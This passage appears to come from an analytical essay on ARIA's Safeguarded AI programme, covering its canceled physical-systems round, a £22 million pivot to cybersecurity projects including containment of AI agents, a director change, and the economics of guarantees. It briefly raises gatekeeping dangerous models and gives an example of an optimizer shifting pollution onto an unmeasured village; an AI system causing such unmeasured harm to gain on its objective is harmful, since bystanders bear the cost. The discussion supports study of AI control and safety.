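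ARIA also canceled a planned second round of projects on physical systems controlled by software, which was meant to show that AI could be useful through a much safer channel than a general-purpose chatbot. Existing projects continued to their planned end. ARIA explained that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper can't restrain people who have another way to use a dangerous model. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple remains a technical adviser.

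These reasons do not include uncertainty sets proving too conservative or the mathematics failing. Knightian uncertainty and imprecise probabilities remain in the programme, and Ammann's document still lists energy, transport and medical devices as later applications. An agency has an incentive to present its own changes favorably, but the new budget is consistent with the explanation.

The change counts against the expectation that successful demonstrations would lead rivals to accept a common gatekeeper in time. It also leaves the claim about competitiveness largely untested, because the canceled round would have provided some of the most relevant evidence on the cost of guarantees in physical systems.

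Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because a company that buys a verified firewall benefits even if its competitors don't. Protection against harm relocation usually lacks this advantage. When an optimizer moves pollution into a village where nobody measures it, the company running the optimizer saves money and the villagers bear the harm, so the company has little commercial reason to pay for a wider uncertainty set.
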